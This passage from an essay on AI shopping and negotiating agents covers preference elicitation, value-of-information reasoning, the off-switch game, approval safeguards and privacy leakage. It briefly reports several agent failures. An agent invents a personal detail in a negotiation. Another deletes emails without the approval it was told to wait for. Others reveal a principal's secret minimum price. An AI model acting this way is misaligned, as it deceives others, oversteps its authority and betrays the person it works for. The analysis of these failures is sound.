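With *m* = 0.61, this is about 0.34. Under the same assumption, the agent's pick from the ten books gives the person, on average, 34% of the improvement over a random pick that choosing for themselves would give. The agent's pick is worth having if the person would otherwise get a random book, but not if they could spend a minute looking at the covers.

Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. Some books appeal to almost everybody, so an agent given no information about the participant could probably score above 50% by ranking popular books first. In the lottery experiment, an agent without such information scored 65% on choices between two options. The value of the chat is the difference between 61% and what such an agent would score on these books, and that difference could be quite small.

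When MovieLens members later gave two films different ratings, their own earlier guesses had put the films in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders and 56% for the website's own system. But these figures cover only films that people had chosen to watch, and they measure accuracy against people's opinions afterwards. Project Swap measured it against a ranking by interest, which is itself a stated preference, so an agent could match the ranking perfectly and still choose a disappointing book.

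According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants. One would expect this if elicitation is the weakest step in delegation. Anthropic has an interest in concluding that its model negotiates competently, but its explanation is believable because the agents were right about only 61% of pairs, and even a perfect negotiator with that error rate can't reliably get people the books they want.

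Acting on a poor guess about someone can also be worse than not guessing. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026), a language model interviewed people about housing to get a first estimate of what they cared about. When the model set the weights directly, the estimates were less accurate than a fixed starting assumption. When Eichelbeck and colleagues treated the model's output as uncertain, pairwise accuracy was 25% better. A person who mentions a garden twice in an interview may want one badly or may only be making conversation.

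### The second snowboard

In Anthropic's first market, *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled with each other for a week, and could not ask their principals further questions. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants were broadly satisfied.

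When people came to exchange the goods, one found that Claude had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic notes that a human probably would not have bought it, but also finds it uncanny how accurately Claude had modelled his preferences.

Both reactions are reasonable, because the agent judged his taste correctly but not what he wanted. A second identical snowboard is worth far less to a person than the first, and information about which snowboards they like would not reveal that they already own one. An investment agent could make the same mistake by buying a client a technology fund she would have liked if her pension weren't already full of the same companies. The shopping agent only had to ask him whether he already owned the snowboard. This is an easy kind of question, since people answer questions about plain facts much more consistently than questions about their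 feelings.

Agents can also make up information they lack. One participant offered colleagues a free day with her dog, and during the negotiation an agent said its reply was slow because it had just moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a human chatting online. The colleagues and the dog still enjoyed their day, but an agent could also invent a detail that affects the deal, such as a budget.

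Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market alongside the real one. Every agent in the real market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In two of the other versions, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

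The participants hardly noticed a difference between the deals made by Opus agents and those made by Haiku agents. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that people can't tell the difference. The 17 to 11 split is in the direction we would expect if they could, and a survey of only 28 people could easily have missed a real ability to do so. People may also care more about getting a bicycle than about saving $3 on it. But participants could see the results of all four markets when they answered. Ordinary customers, like the traveller who never saw the $980 flight, have nothing to compare, so satisfaction ratings are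 a poor way to find out whether an agent serves its principal well.

### Skill in giving instructions

In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain hard gained nothing detectable from it. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices these sellers had named in their interviews. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, and reports the same for negotiating outcomes in Project Swap.

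The economists Imas, Lee and Misra found nearly the reverse in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Their participants wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated the price of a used Toyota. They wrote one set for the buyer's agent and one for the seller's, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between those prices split a gain of $4,000. At $19,500, for example, the seller gained $1,500 and the buyer $2,500.

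Everyone in the experiment had the same goal, to capture as much of the $4,000 as possible. Although the agents were similar, their results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, which suggests that finding out what people want is not the only obstacle to delegation. A numerical representation of the instructions explained 63% of the variation, although part of that may come from fitting so many features of the text. The writers' personal characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17%, even though the agents never saw them. Better models made little difference.

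Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency", and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. The lottery experiment is consistent with this concern, since people who were more comfortable with AI lost less by writing a prompt instead of providing their past choices.

Anthropic acknowledges the tension between the two sets of results. One likely reason is that Claude interviewed the participants and their answers shaped the agent's instructions, so a poor writer could still end up with decent instructions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li et al., 2025) found that answering a model's questions took people less effort than writing prompts and brought up considerations they had not thought of. The participants were also Anthropic employees, who are presumably better than most people at instructing Claude, so differences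 in their instructions would explain less of the variation in results. And Anthropic compared its strongest model with its smallest, a bigger gap than many customers would face when choosing between products.

If the interview is the reason, it could help the people who now get the least from agents. Researchers could test this by repeating the Toyota negotiation with half the participants answering a model's questions and half writing their own instructions. If the interviews narrowed the price gap between fluent and less fluent participants, developers would have good reason to replace the empty text box with a few questions.

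## When and how an agent should ask

An agent that questions its principal has to decide what to ask and when to stop. If it asks too little, it may buy the wrong thing, but answering thirty questions about a flight may take as much effort as booking it. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a method for this trade-off, which is to compare the time and patience a question takes with how much the answer would improve the decision.

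### The value of a question

The value of a question is the result an agent can expect if it makes the best use of the answer, minus the result it can expect from its best choice without asking:

value = expected result with the answer − expected result without it

Suppose the traveller to Washington can choose between a convenient ticket and one that costs $200 less but has a long layover. For a traveller who minds long layovers, this layover is as bad as losing $500. The agent knows that 30% of travellers mind them, but not whether its principal does.

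If the agent books the cheap ticket without asking, the expected result is 200 − 0.3 × 500 = $50. The convenient ticket saves $0, so the cheap one is the better guess. If the agent asks first, it can buy the cheap ticket for the 70% who don't mind and the convenient ticket for everyone else, for an expected result of 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 0 = $140. Asking is therefore worth $90, and the agent should ask unless answering is more than $90 of trouble.

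This assumes that everybody answers correctly. Suppose instead that travellers give the right answer only 80% of the time, whether or not they mind:

| Traveller | Answer | Share of travellers | Ticket bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind | Right | 56% | Cheap | +$200 |
| Doesn't mind | Wrong | 14% | Convenient | $0 |
| Minds | Right | 24% | Convenient | $0 |
| Minds | Wrong | 6% | Cheap | −$300 |

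The expected result falls to 0.56 × 200 − 0.06 × 300 = $94, so the question is worth $44. One wrong answer in five cuts the question's value by about half. If only 61% of answers are right, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would do just as well by always buying the cheap ticket.

The value also depends on how common the dislike is. If only 5% of travellers minded layovers, a perfectly accurate answer would be worth $15. It would be worth the most, $120, if 40% minded, because the two tickets would then be equally good guesses.

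Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. Suppose half of all travellers prefer a window seat and half an aisle seat, and getting the right one is worth $5. The agent is less sure about the seat than about the layover, but asking about the seat is worth only $2.50.

### Letting the person decide

AI safety researchers reached a similar calculation by asking why a machine would let a person correct it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both score points for giving the human what she wants, but only the human knows what that is. Researchers now call these assistance games. The shared score gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, so a designer doesn't have to program either behaviour separately.

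One of their examples shows why watching someone's choices may not be the best way to learn from them. A woman values paperclips at 0.52 each and staples at 0.48. She can make two items herself, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips. A robot that started with no idea of her tastes would conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

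Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the idea to a single decision. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human veto it. If the human always vetoes bad actions and allows good ones, the robot never loses by waiting for her decision. It gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either way. Its gain over its best alternative is the smaller of two amounts:

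chance the action is good × average gain if good

chance the action is bad × average loss if bad

In the flight example, the cheap ticket has a 70% chance of a $200 gain and a 30% chance of a $300 loss. Weighted by probability, the gain is $140 and the loss is $90. Letting the traveller decide avoids the expected loss, so it is worth $90, the same as the value of the question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this parallel with the value of information.

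The result depends on the person deciding well. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car can be fairly sure what it ought to do and the toddler is likely to make a bad decision.

Asking is safer than deferring in one respect, because the agent can give an unreliable answer little weight. If travellers got the layover question right only 55% of the time, an agent that left the booking to them would expect $36.50, less than the $50 from booking the cheap ticket without asking. An agent that only asked could still book the cheap ticket and lose only the time spent asking. But a person who has just said "no long layovers" will reasonably object if the agent books a long one anyway, so an agent that doubts an answer should say so.

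*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) later relaxed the assumption that the human chooses rationally, but its method still assumes the human has full information about the goal. For a personal agent, the second assumption is more doubtful. For example, a traveller who has never had a long layover may not know how much they would mind one.

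### Putting the rule into an agent

A real agent rarely knows that 30% of travellers mind layovers, so it has to estimate such numbers. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for language models to do this. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want, imagines the possible answers to each question, and works out how good its best action would be after each answer. It then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If no question would help enough to outweigh the penalty, the model stops asking and acts.

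Dong and colleagues tested the method on choosing flights, shopping, and a version of 20 Questions in which the model had to identify either an animal, for 1 point, or a patient's illness, for 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both cases. When identifying the illness, the agent using the method kept asking questions for several rounds after an agent that stopped at a fixed level of confidence had finished. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task.

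The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty in one series of tests, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The method must have overestimated the value of its questions. This may be partly because the models' probabilities were less accurate for illnesses than for animals.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, used a similar method without limiting users to multiple-choice answers. One test involved cooking for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Their agent satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it had no prior information about, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that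 always asked, but only when given examples of other people's preferences. Without those examples, it roughly matched the agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions.

In a separate test on ambiguous questions, reasoning models left to use their own judgement asked few clarifying questions, and extra reasoning effort did not make them ask more. The extra effort apparently went into improving their answers to questions they might have misunderstood.

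Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent also asked less when users could correct it afterwards. Suppose the traveller can swap the cheap ticket for the convenient one for a $30 fee. If everyone who minds the layover notices it in time, booking first has an expected result of 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 30 = $131, only $9 less than asking. If half of them don't notice in time, the expected result falls to about $90. An agent should therefore rely on corrections only when the person is likely to spot the mistake and can undo it cheaply.

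Both studies used simulated users, and the researchers chose how much to penalize a question. Real people differ in how much questions bother them, and the same person may be less patient in a taxi than at home. Answering some questions also means giving up some privacy, since an agent could often make a better choice if it knew about someone's health or debts. Dong and colleagues think users should be able to decline any question and tell the agent to go ahead.

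### Five minutes with open questions

These methods help an agent choose among possible questions, but someone still has to think of good ones. A language model can write its own questions instead of choosing from a list. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to write the most informative question it could, given the conversation so far. A participant answered, and the model kept asking new questions for five minutes. The model then read the whole conversation and predicted the participant's answers to new cases. Participants found answering questions easier than writing prompts.

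The 388 participants each worked on one of three tasks: deciding which news articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some answered open questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples the model had invented. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and in the news task some labelled real articles.

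For news and email addresses, the model predicted people's choices better after they answered open questions than after they wrote a paragraph. For stealing bread, the two methods worked about equally well. Perhaps people can write down most of what they think about stealing bread, but few have a complete rule for email addresses until they see an unusual one.

The main score rewarded methods that learned quickly. When Li and colleagues scored only the predictions made after the full five minutes, asking questions usually still worked better, but the difference was not always statistically reliable. Further questions seemed to add little after a while. With only 19 to 31 people for each combination of method and subject, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

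Li and colleagues had also tried letting people chat freely with the model. It sometimes repeated itself or lost track of the task by following the person's latest remark, so they limited it to one type of question at a time. Newer models probably stay on the subject better, but human interviewers can also follow one interesting answer too far.

### Inferring answers to questions nobody asked

Five questions cannot cover everything that might matter. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask an AI assistant about a headache. One is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen, while the other is running a marathon tomorrow and wants fast relief. A request like this can involve 20 to 30 kinds of preference, but each person cares about only two to four.

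Their system, Pep, uses the fact that preferences tend to go together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a third of travellers are comfort-seekers, of whom 70% mind long layovers and 80% want a central hotel. The rest are bargain-hunters, of whom 10% mind long layovers and 20% want a central hotel. Overall, 30% mind long layovers and 40% want a central hotel.

If a traveller says she minds layovers, the chance that she is a comfort-seeker rises from 33% to 78% (0.233 ÷ 0.3). The chance that she wants a central hotel rises with it:

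0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.2 ≈ 67%

A user's answer about flights can also help an agent infer their hotel preferences. Pep learns such links from many people's complete profiles. With a new user, it starts from what people typically want, chooses the question whose answer should reveal most about the whole profile, updates its estimates, and repeats. After five questions, it fills in the remaining preferences and passes the profile to a language model, which writes the reply.

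Bose and colleagues scored the replies on a scale from 0, for a reply written with no knowledge of the user's preferences, to 100, for one written with full knowledge. Pep averaged 80.8% across four subjects, including medicine and mathematics. A language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for good final replies averaged 68.5%. Pep also needed only a third to a fifth as many interactions. The trained model had settled on questions that seemed useful for most people, and in mathematics it asked every user the same ones, whatever they answered. Its training gave only one score at the end of each conversation, which provided little information about which questions had helped.

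A system that asked nothing and assumed that everyone had average preferences scored 75.5%, so Pep's five questions added only about 5 points. Most of that gain came from knowing how preferences correlate, and little came from choosing the questions well. Pep closed 24% of the gap between average preferences and full knowledge after five well-chosen questions, and 21% after five random ones.

Bose and colleagues merely told a small language model to ask informative questions, and it scored about 25%, far below the system that asked nothing. Asking can apparently make things worse when an agent has good information about people in general but little skill at interpreting answers.

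Inference also works badly for unusual people. In the invented example, a third of the travellers who mind layovers don't want a central hotel. An agent that assumes they do might cost them $40 a night, but they can probably correct the mistake. It could do far more harm by assuming that someone with a headache isn't pregnant because most people aren't. Even if only 2% of users are pregnant, the question is worth asking when a wrong guess is thousands of times worse than the trouble of answering.

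Pep has so far been tested only with simulated users, and it needs complete profiles from many people before it can start. A shop or a bank may have such data, but a new personal agent may not.

### What an agent may reveal

An agent that writes emails or arranges meetings also has to know what it may tell other people. This is hard to put into a rule, because someone may be happy for a friend to know that they have been unwell but not which hospital they went to. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, therefore asked people to judge specific messages.

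For each situation, a language model wrote nine versions of a message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one situation, a person tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, who has survived violence by a partner. The least revealing version mentions only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version names Emily, the park where she jogs and the place where she attends meetings. Participants said yes or no to each version, and the pattern of answers showed where their boundary lay.

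The revised study has 1,650 boundaries from 169 people in 60 situations. In 72% of cases, people accepted some versions and rejected others, so a single permission to "share health information" would have missed most of what they wanted. Two boundaries that the same person set in different situations agreed on 64% of the nine versions, on average. Two people judging the same situation from the same role agreed on 59%, while random yes-or-no answers would agree on 50%. So neither a person's earlier choices nor other people's choices are a very good guide to a new situation.

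Guo and colleagues also told half the participants that an AI agent would send the message automatically. This made people more sensitive to identifying details, but not more cautious overall. When the information was about the sender, the proportion of recipients comfortable with messages that named the sender fell by 28 to 30 percentage points. Senders also became less willing to let an agent share most such messages. But recipients became more comfortable with detailed messages about other people who couldn't be identified. An agent therefore can't assume it may send whatever its principal would have sent personally.

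The researchers picked these situations because sharing the information could break social norms, so everyday messages would probably cause less disagreement. The messages were also imagined, and people might object less, or more, if the story were really about them.

Few people would judge nine versions of every message, but an agent could often ask about fewer. On average, people were less willing to accept a message as detail and identification increased. Someone who accepts the middle version will probably also accept the three others that are no more detailed and no more identifying, so one response suggests the answer for four of the nine. Someone who rejects it will probably also reject the three others that are at least as detailed and as identifying. The agent could then ask about one of the remaining corners, such as a very detailed message without a name.

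### When the person has no answer yet

All of these methods work best if people can answer the questions. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes someone shopping for hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. Lug depth affects which ground the boots can safely handle, but asking this shopper how deep the lugs should be is useless. In terms of the flight example, the answer may be so inaccurate that the question is worth nothing.

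Their model of such users, CoPref, divides product features into three kinds, using a scheme from economics. People can state a preference about "search" features, such as price, when asked. They need to see examples to form a preference about "experience" features, such as the style of a neckline. They need an explanation to form one about "credence" features, such as the difference between two fabrics. The simulated user starts out aware of only a few of their preferences and gains others when the agent asks, shows examples or explains, depending on the kind of feature.

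To test the idea with real people, Saracay and colleagues had 25 participants imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 asked for examples or an explanation at least once, and 44% asked for both. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

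This is good evidence that people often want help before they answer, but weaker evidence that the help revealed what they wanted, because any preference they typed counted as a success. People can produce an answer on the spot and then stick to it, as they did with prices that started from a random number. A stronger study would have asked the same people again a week later, or after they had worn the sweater.

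Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a shopping test with simulated CoPref users. An agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the preferences they have become aware of. The agent succeeds only if the user picks the exact item they had in mind, which comes from a real person's purchases or ratings.

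The best of five models succeeded 56% of the time with clothes, 46% with films and 20% with books. The main problem was eliciting preferences, not searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but succeeded only 28% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation.

The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none regularly explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions only confirmed things the user had already made clear. It did worse with films and books than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini, which used all its turns and helped users become aware of more preferences. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's item descriptions with complete ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%.

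The scores probably exaggerate how badly a shopper would fare. A person who wanted one blue sweater might be just as happy with a similar one, but CoShop counts that as a failure. Some of the simulated users are also unrealistic. The test sorts features into the three kinds according to past purchases, and for books it treats the author's name as a credence feature for every user, although real readers can have a favourite author without a technical explanation. Newer models than these five are now available and may explain more.

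A deeper problem is that the item a CoShop user has in mind fixes all of their preferences from the start. The conversation makes the user aware of these preferences, but the user doesn't really construct them. So an agent in this test can fail to teach a user, but it can't talk them into wanting something else.

### When teaching becomes steering

An agent's explanations can change what a real shopper thinks they want. Explaining lug depth helps a hiker choose boots, but it also makes lug depth seem important. If the agent never mentions weight, the hiker may end up with heavy boots and believe they wanted deep lugs all along. This can happen even if everything the agent said was true.

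Teaching gives people information that helps them choose according to their own circumstances and values, while steering moves them towards an option that the agent, or the company behind it, favours for other reasons. Intentions are a poor way to tell the two apart. The Canadian financial advisers who put clients into expensive funds mostly believed in those funds, and a language model may be biased towards certain products merely because its training data was.

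Li and colleagues partly checked for this by comparing how two groups judged the test cases. One group had answered GPT-4's questions, and the other had written a paragraph. Similar shares of the two groups said yes to each case, so the questions did not seem to push people in a general direction. But opposite changes in different people could have cancelled out, and the study did not test questions from an agent used to sell something.

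A more demanding test would give people agents with opposite interests. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 hikers to each of two agents that know the same facts about the same boots. One agent's company earns more from leather boots and the other's from synthetic ones. Random assignment makes the groups' needs similar, so if both agents only teach, about the same share of each group should choose leather. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second choose leather, at least one agent has swayed people for reasons unrelated to their needs. With groups this size, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 30.

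Equal shares would not show that neither agent steers people, because both might push them towards more expensive boots. The researchers would need a third group that reads an independent guide. They should also record facts such as the width of people's feet and the ground they walk on. Good teaching should lead hikers with different needs to choose more varied boots, while steering tends to make their choices more alike.

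Afterwards, the researchers could show everyone what the other agent had told its users and let them exchange their boots for free. If many people did, that would suggest the first conversation had left out something important. The researchers could conclude less from a small number of exchanges, since people like to stay consistent with their earlier choices.

This test can detect influence even when neither agent is dishonest. The crash investor might put half her money in shares if an agent asked her about a crash, and all of it if the agent asked about retirement. A difference between two groups of similar investors, each asked one of these questions, would show that the agent's choice of topic had influenced their portfolios.

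An agent can run a small version of the same test on itself by asking her both questions and comparing the portfolios they lead to. If the portfolios match, the order of the questions probably didn't matter much. If they differ, the agent should show her both, with the likely loss in a crash and the likely income in retirement for each, and tell her that her answers support either one.

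## How far an agent may act on what it has learned

Asking good questions doesn't ensure that an agent will use the answers as its principal would want. Suppose a travel agent has asked the right questions and knows that its principal would pay up to $1,400 to avoid a long layover. It could use this knowledge to find a $980 flight. It could also book a $1,390 ticket that earns its operator a commission, or buy a ticket when the principal only wanted to see what was available.

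Good elicitation doesn't guarantee that an agent has the authority to act or that it is loyal to its principal. Authority is what the agent may do without asking its principal again. A friend who knows exactly which sofa you would like still shouldn't buy it with your card without asking. Loyalty means serving the principal's interests when they conflict with those of the agent's operator, a seller or anyone else. A disloyal agent can do more harm with an accurate model of its principal, because it knows how much they will put up with.

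### Which decisions to hand over

People often let others decide for them despite some conflict of interest. A saver may use an adviser whose fees she would rather not pay, because the adviser knows more than she does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when this is rational. In its model, this depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the options it has that the principal lacks.

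One theorem shows that a principal should let an agent make every decision for her only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. If they disagreed about even one pair of options, a decision could be between those two, and she would do better to make it herself.

Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains either a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225, all equally likely. The average is a loss of $12.50, so on her own she leaves the box shut and gets nothing. Bob can rule out one of the amounts before he decides, but he weighs each amount by its square root, so to him losing $400 is only twice as bad as gaining $100 is good. He therefore sometimes opens a box that Alice would want to leave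 shut.

There are 12 equally likely combinations of the amount in the box and the amount Bob rules out. Letting Bob decide earns Alice about $23 on average. She would earn about $29 if he shared her attitude to money. This difference in values costs her about $6, but his information is worth more than that, so she should let him decide for any fee below $23.

Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and still conclude that Alice should delegate. By the calculation above, she would lose about $27. Their scoring method subtracts the fee from the contents of the box, which gives Bob too much credit for leaving boxes shut. The example still supports their general point if the fee is lower.

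A principal could sensibly let an agent reorder printer ink but not choose her pension, even if it understands her equally well in both areas. Giving an agent a wider range of actions can make delegation better or worse. An investment agent that can borrow money and trade derivatives has more ways to help its client, but it can also lose more than she invested.

The model assumes that both sides have consistent preferences, which people often don't. If someone picks one of two bets when choosing between them but puts a higher price on the other, it is unclear what near-perfect agreement with them would mean. This strengthens the case against handing over every decision. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error which decisions to delegate, but they note that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. People can't, for example, try out ten pensions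 before choosing one.

### What each safeguard catches

People use several safeguards to limit an agent's authority. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users always allow an action, block it or require approval each time. For example, someone might let Claude read their calendar but have it ask before sending an invitation. For longer tasks, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has a "Plan Mode", in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before work starts.

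These safeguards differ in what they catch when an agent has misread the goal. Take the traveller who asked for the "cheapest" flight and would have hated the $900 ticket with the 26-hour layover:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A visible problem, such as a wrong date or a layover shown in the request | The better $980 flight, if the request does not mention it |
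| Approval of a plan | A wrong approach, such as "pick the lowest fare, whatever the travel time" | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Spending limit | Purchases above the limit | Any bad purchase below the limit |
| Reversible steps, such as a refundable fare | Mistakes the traveller notices in time | Mistakes the traveller notices after the deadline |
| Advice only | Anything the traveller recognises as wrong before buying | Good flights that the agent left off its list |

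Having the principal approve a plan is probably the best of these safeguards for exposing a misread goal. Someone who never thought to mention layovers may well think of them on reading "whatever the travel time" in the plan. A spending limit reveals nothing about the goal and can make matters worse. A $1,000 limit allows both tickets, but lowering it to $900 rules out the one the traveller would have preferred. However, a limit is the only one of these safeguards that works when nobody is paying attention.

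Anthropic reports that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out the repeated requests for approval. It gives no figures, but even careful people have good reason to do this. Suppose one request in 50 contains a mistake and a typical mistake costs $10. Reading a request properly then saves 20 cents on average. If reading takes a minute and the user values a minute at 30 cents, it makes sense to click "approve" without reading. If the agent improves until only one request in 500 is wrong, reading saves just 2 cents. Reading therefore becomes less worthwhile as the agent gets better, but a rare $900 mistake may look just like the routine requests around it.

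An agent can avoid some unthinking approvals by asking only about decisions that are expensive or hard to undo, and by showing the best alternative each time. A principal can easily say yes to "Buy the $900 flight?" without thinking about layovers, but that is harder when the question is "Buy the $900 flight with a 26-hour layover, or the $980 flight with a 3-hour one?"

Requiring approval also fails if the agent doesn't wait for it. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, mentions an AI security researcher at Meta who told her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that the agent deleted emails anyway. An agent can misread or ignore an instruction to wait, but her emails would still have been safe if her email service had required her confirmation for every deletion.

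Developers can also train agents to recognise when they should pause. Anthropic says Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. This suggests that Claude responds to difficulty, but it does not show whether Claude stops at the right moments.

### Agents that people helped to build

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about assuming that principals will grant an agent more authority as they come to trust it. In the study, twelve people in Britain helped design AI agents that would represent them in decisions about home energy, a subject on which few people have settled views.

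Each participant first completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of the participant. In an online interview of about an hour, participants corrected and added to their descriptions. One said, "I would rather be cold and have beautiful windows", a preference that an energy company would be unlikely to learn from a form. Participants then answered three test questions and compared their answers with their agent's. When the two differed a lot, the system updated the description using what the participant had said, and the agent tried again.

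Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about new situations. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but agreement between the agents' answers and the participants' answers ranged from complete to almost none. The agents did best on questions where most participants agreed with each other, where knowing about a particular person matters least. The agents also never chose a neutral answer, although the participants sometimes did.

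One question was about slowing electric car charging when little renewable power is available. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the participant was against. The participants worried about needing the car in a hurry. The interviews had not covered cars, so the agents had to rely on general principles.

Fell suggests that taking part in the interview works as an "overtrust engine", leading participants to trust their agent too much. They saw the agent either answer well or improve after a correction, and they never saw its answers to the later questions. People also tend to like things they helped make, and to believe that flattering, general descriptions apply to them personally. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds.

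With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that taking part caused the trust. Some of the disagreement may also have come from people's own inconsistency on an unfamiliar subject. A larger study could give half the participants an agent that someone else designed for them, and ask everyone to rate their agent before and after seeing how it did on new questions.

Even so, the study exposes a flaw in testing an agent on the same questions its principal used to correct it. A fairer test would use new decisions. The principal could then extend the agent's authority only to the kinds of decision where it did well, so an agent that handled heating tariffs correctly would not also get control of the car. All the participants wanted their agent to start by giving advice and to act only with explicit permission. But part of the agent's appeal was not having to think about energy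 at all, so some participants might soon approve whatever it suggested.

### What a seller can work out

An agent usually serves its principal better the more it knows about them, but it may reveal some of what it knows to others. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for wireless headphones by chatting with an AI seller. In one version, the agent knew only a description of its customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a consultant who flies a lot. The researchers had assigned each description a maximum budget, from $50 to $500, but didn't tell the agent. In the other version, the agent knew the customer's maximum budget and had strict instructions to keep it secret. Another AI model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

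The agent revealed much more about the true figure when it had a description but had never seen the number than when it was trying to keep a budget secret. For every $100 increase in the true figure, the estimates rose by about $100 when the agent had the description, but by only about $21 when it had the secret budget.

Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the conversations, and the estimates still rose by $93 per $100. The information was in how the agent shopped. The student's agent wondered whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical details and did not object to a $400 price. An agent that shops like its principal will naturally behave this way, so telling it to be discreet doesn't solve the problem.

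The customers were imaginary, though, and Alavi and Nozari chose what each was willing to pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the model estimating the budgets may have shared the shopping agent's stereotypes about students and audiophiles. The budget of a real student with expensive taste could be harder to estimate. The seller also charged fixed prices, apart from a small discount, and did not see the estimates. If it had charged each customer the estimated maximum, it would often have lost the sale. For example, the average estimate for the consultant was $260, but the consultant's maximum was $200. Still, a seller could offer discounts to students and not to consultants without exact figures.

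Alavi and Nozari suggest technical defences, such as an intermediary that hides who the customer is, but these make the agent's service less personal. A principal can also limit what they tell the agent. Someone buying headphones might say that they need strong noise cancellation for under $200 without mentioning their career.

Agents sometimes give away secrets more directly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and has a secret minimum of $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts and adds that the owner is keen to sell.

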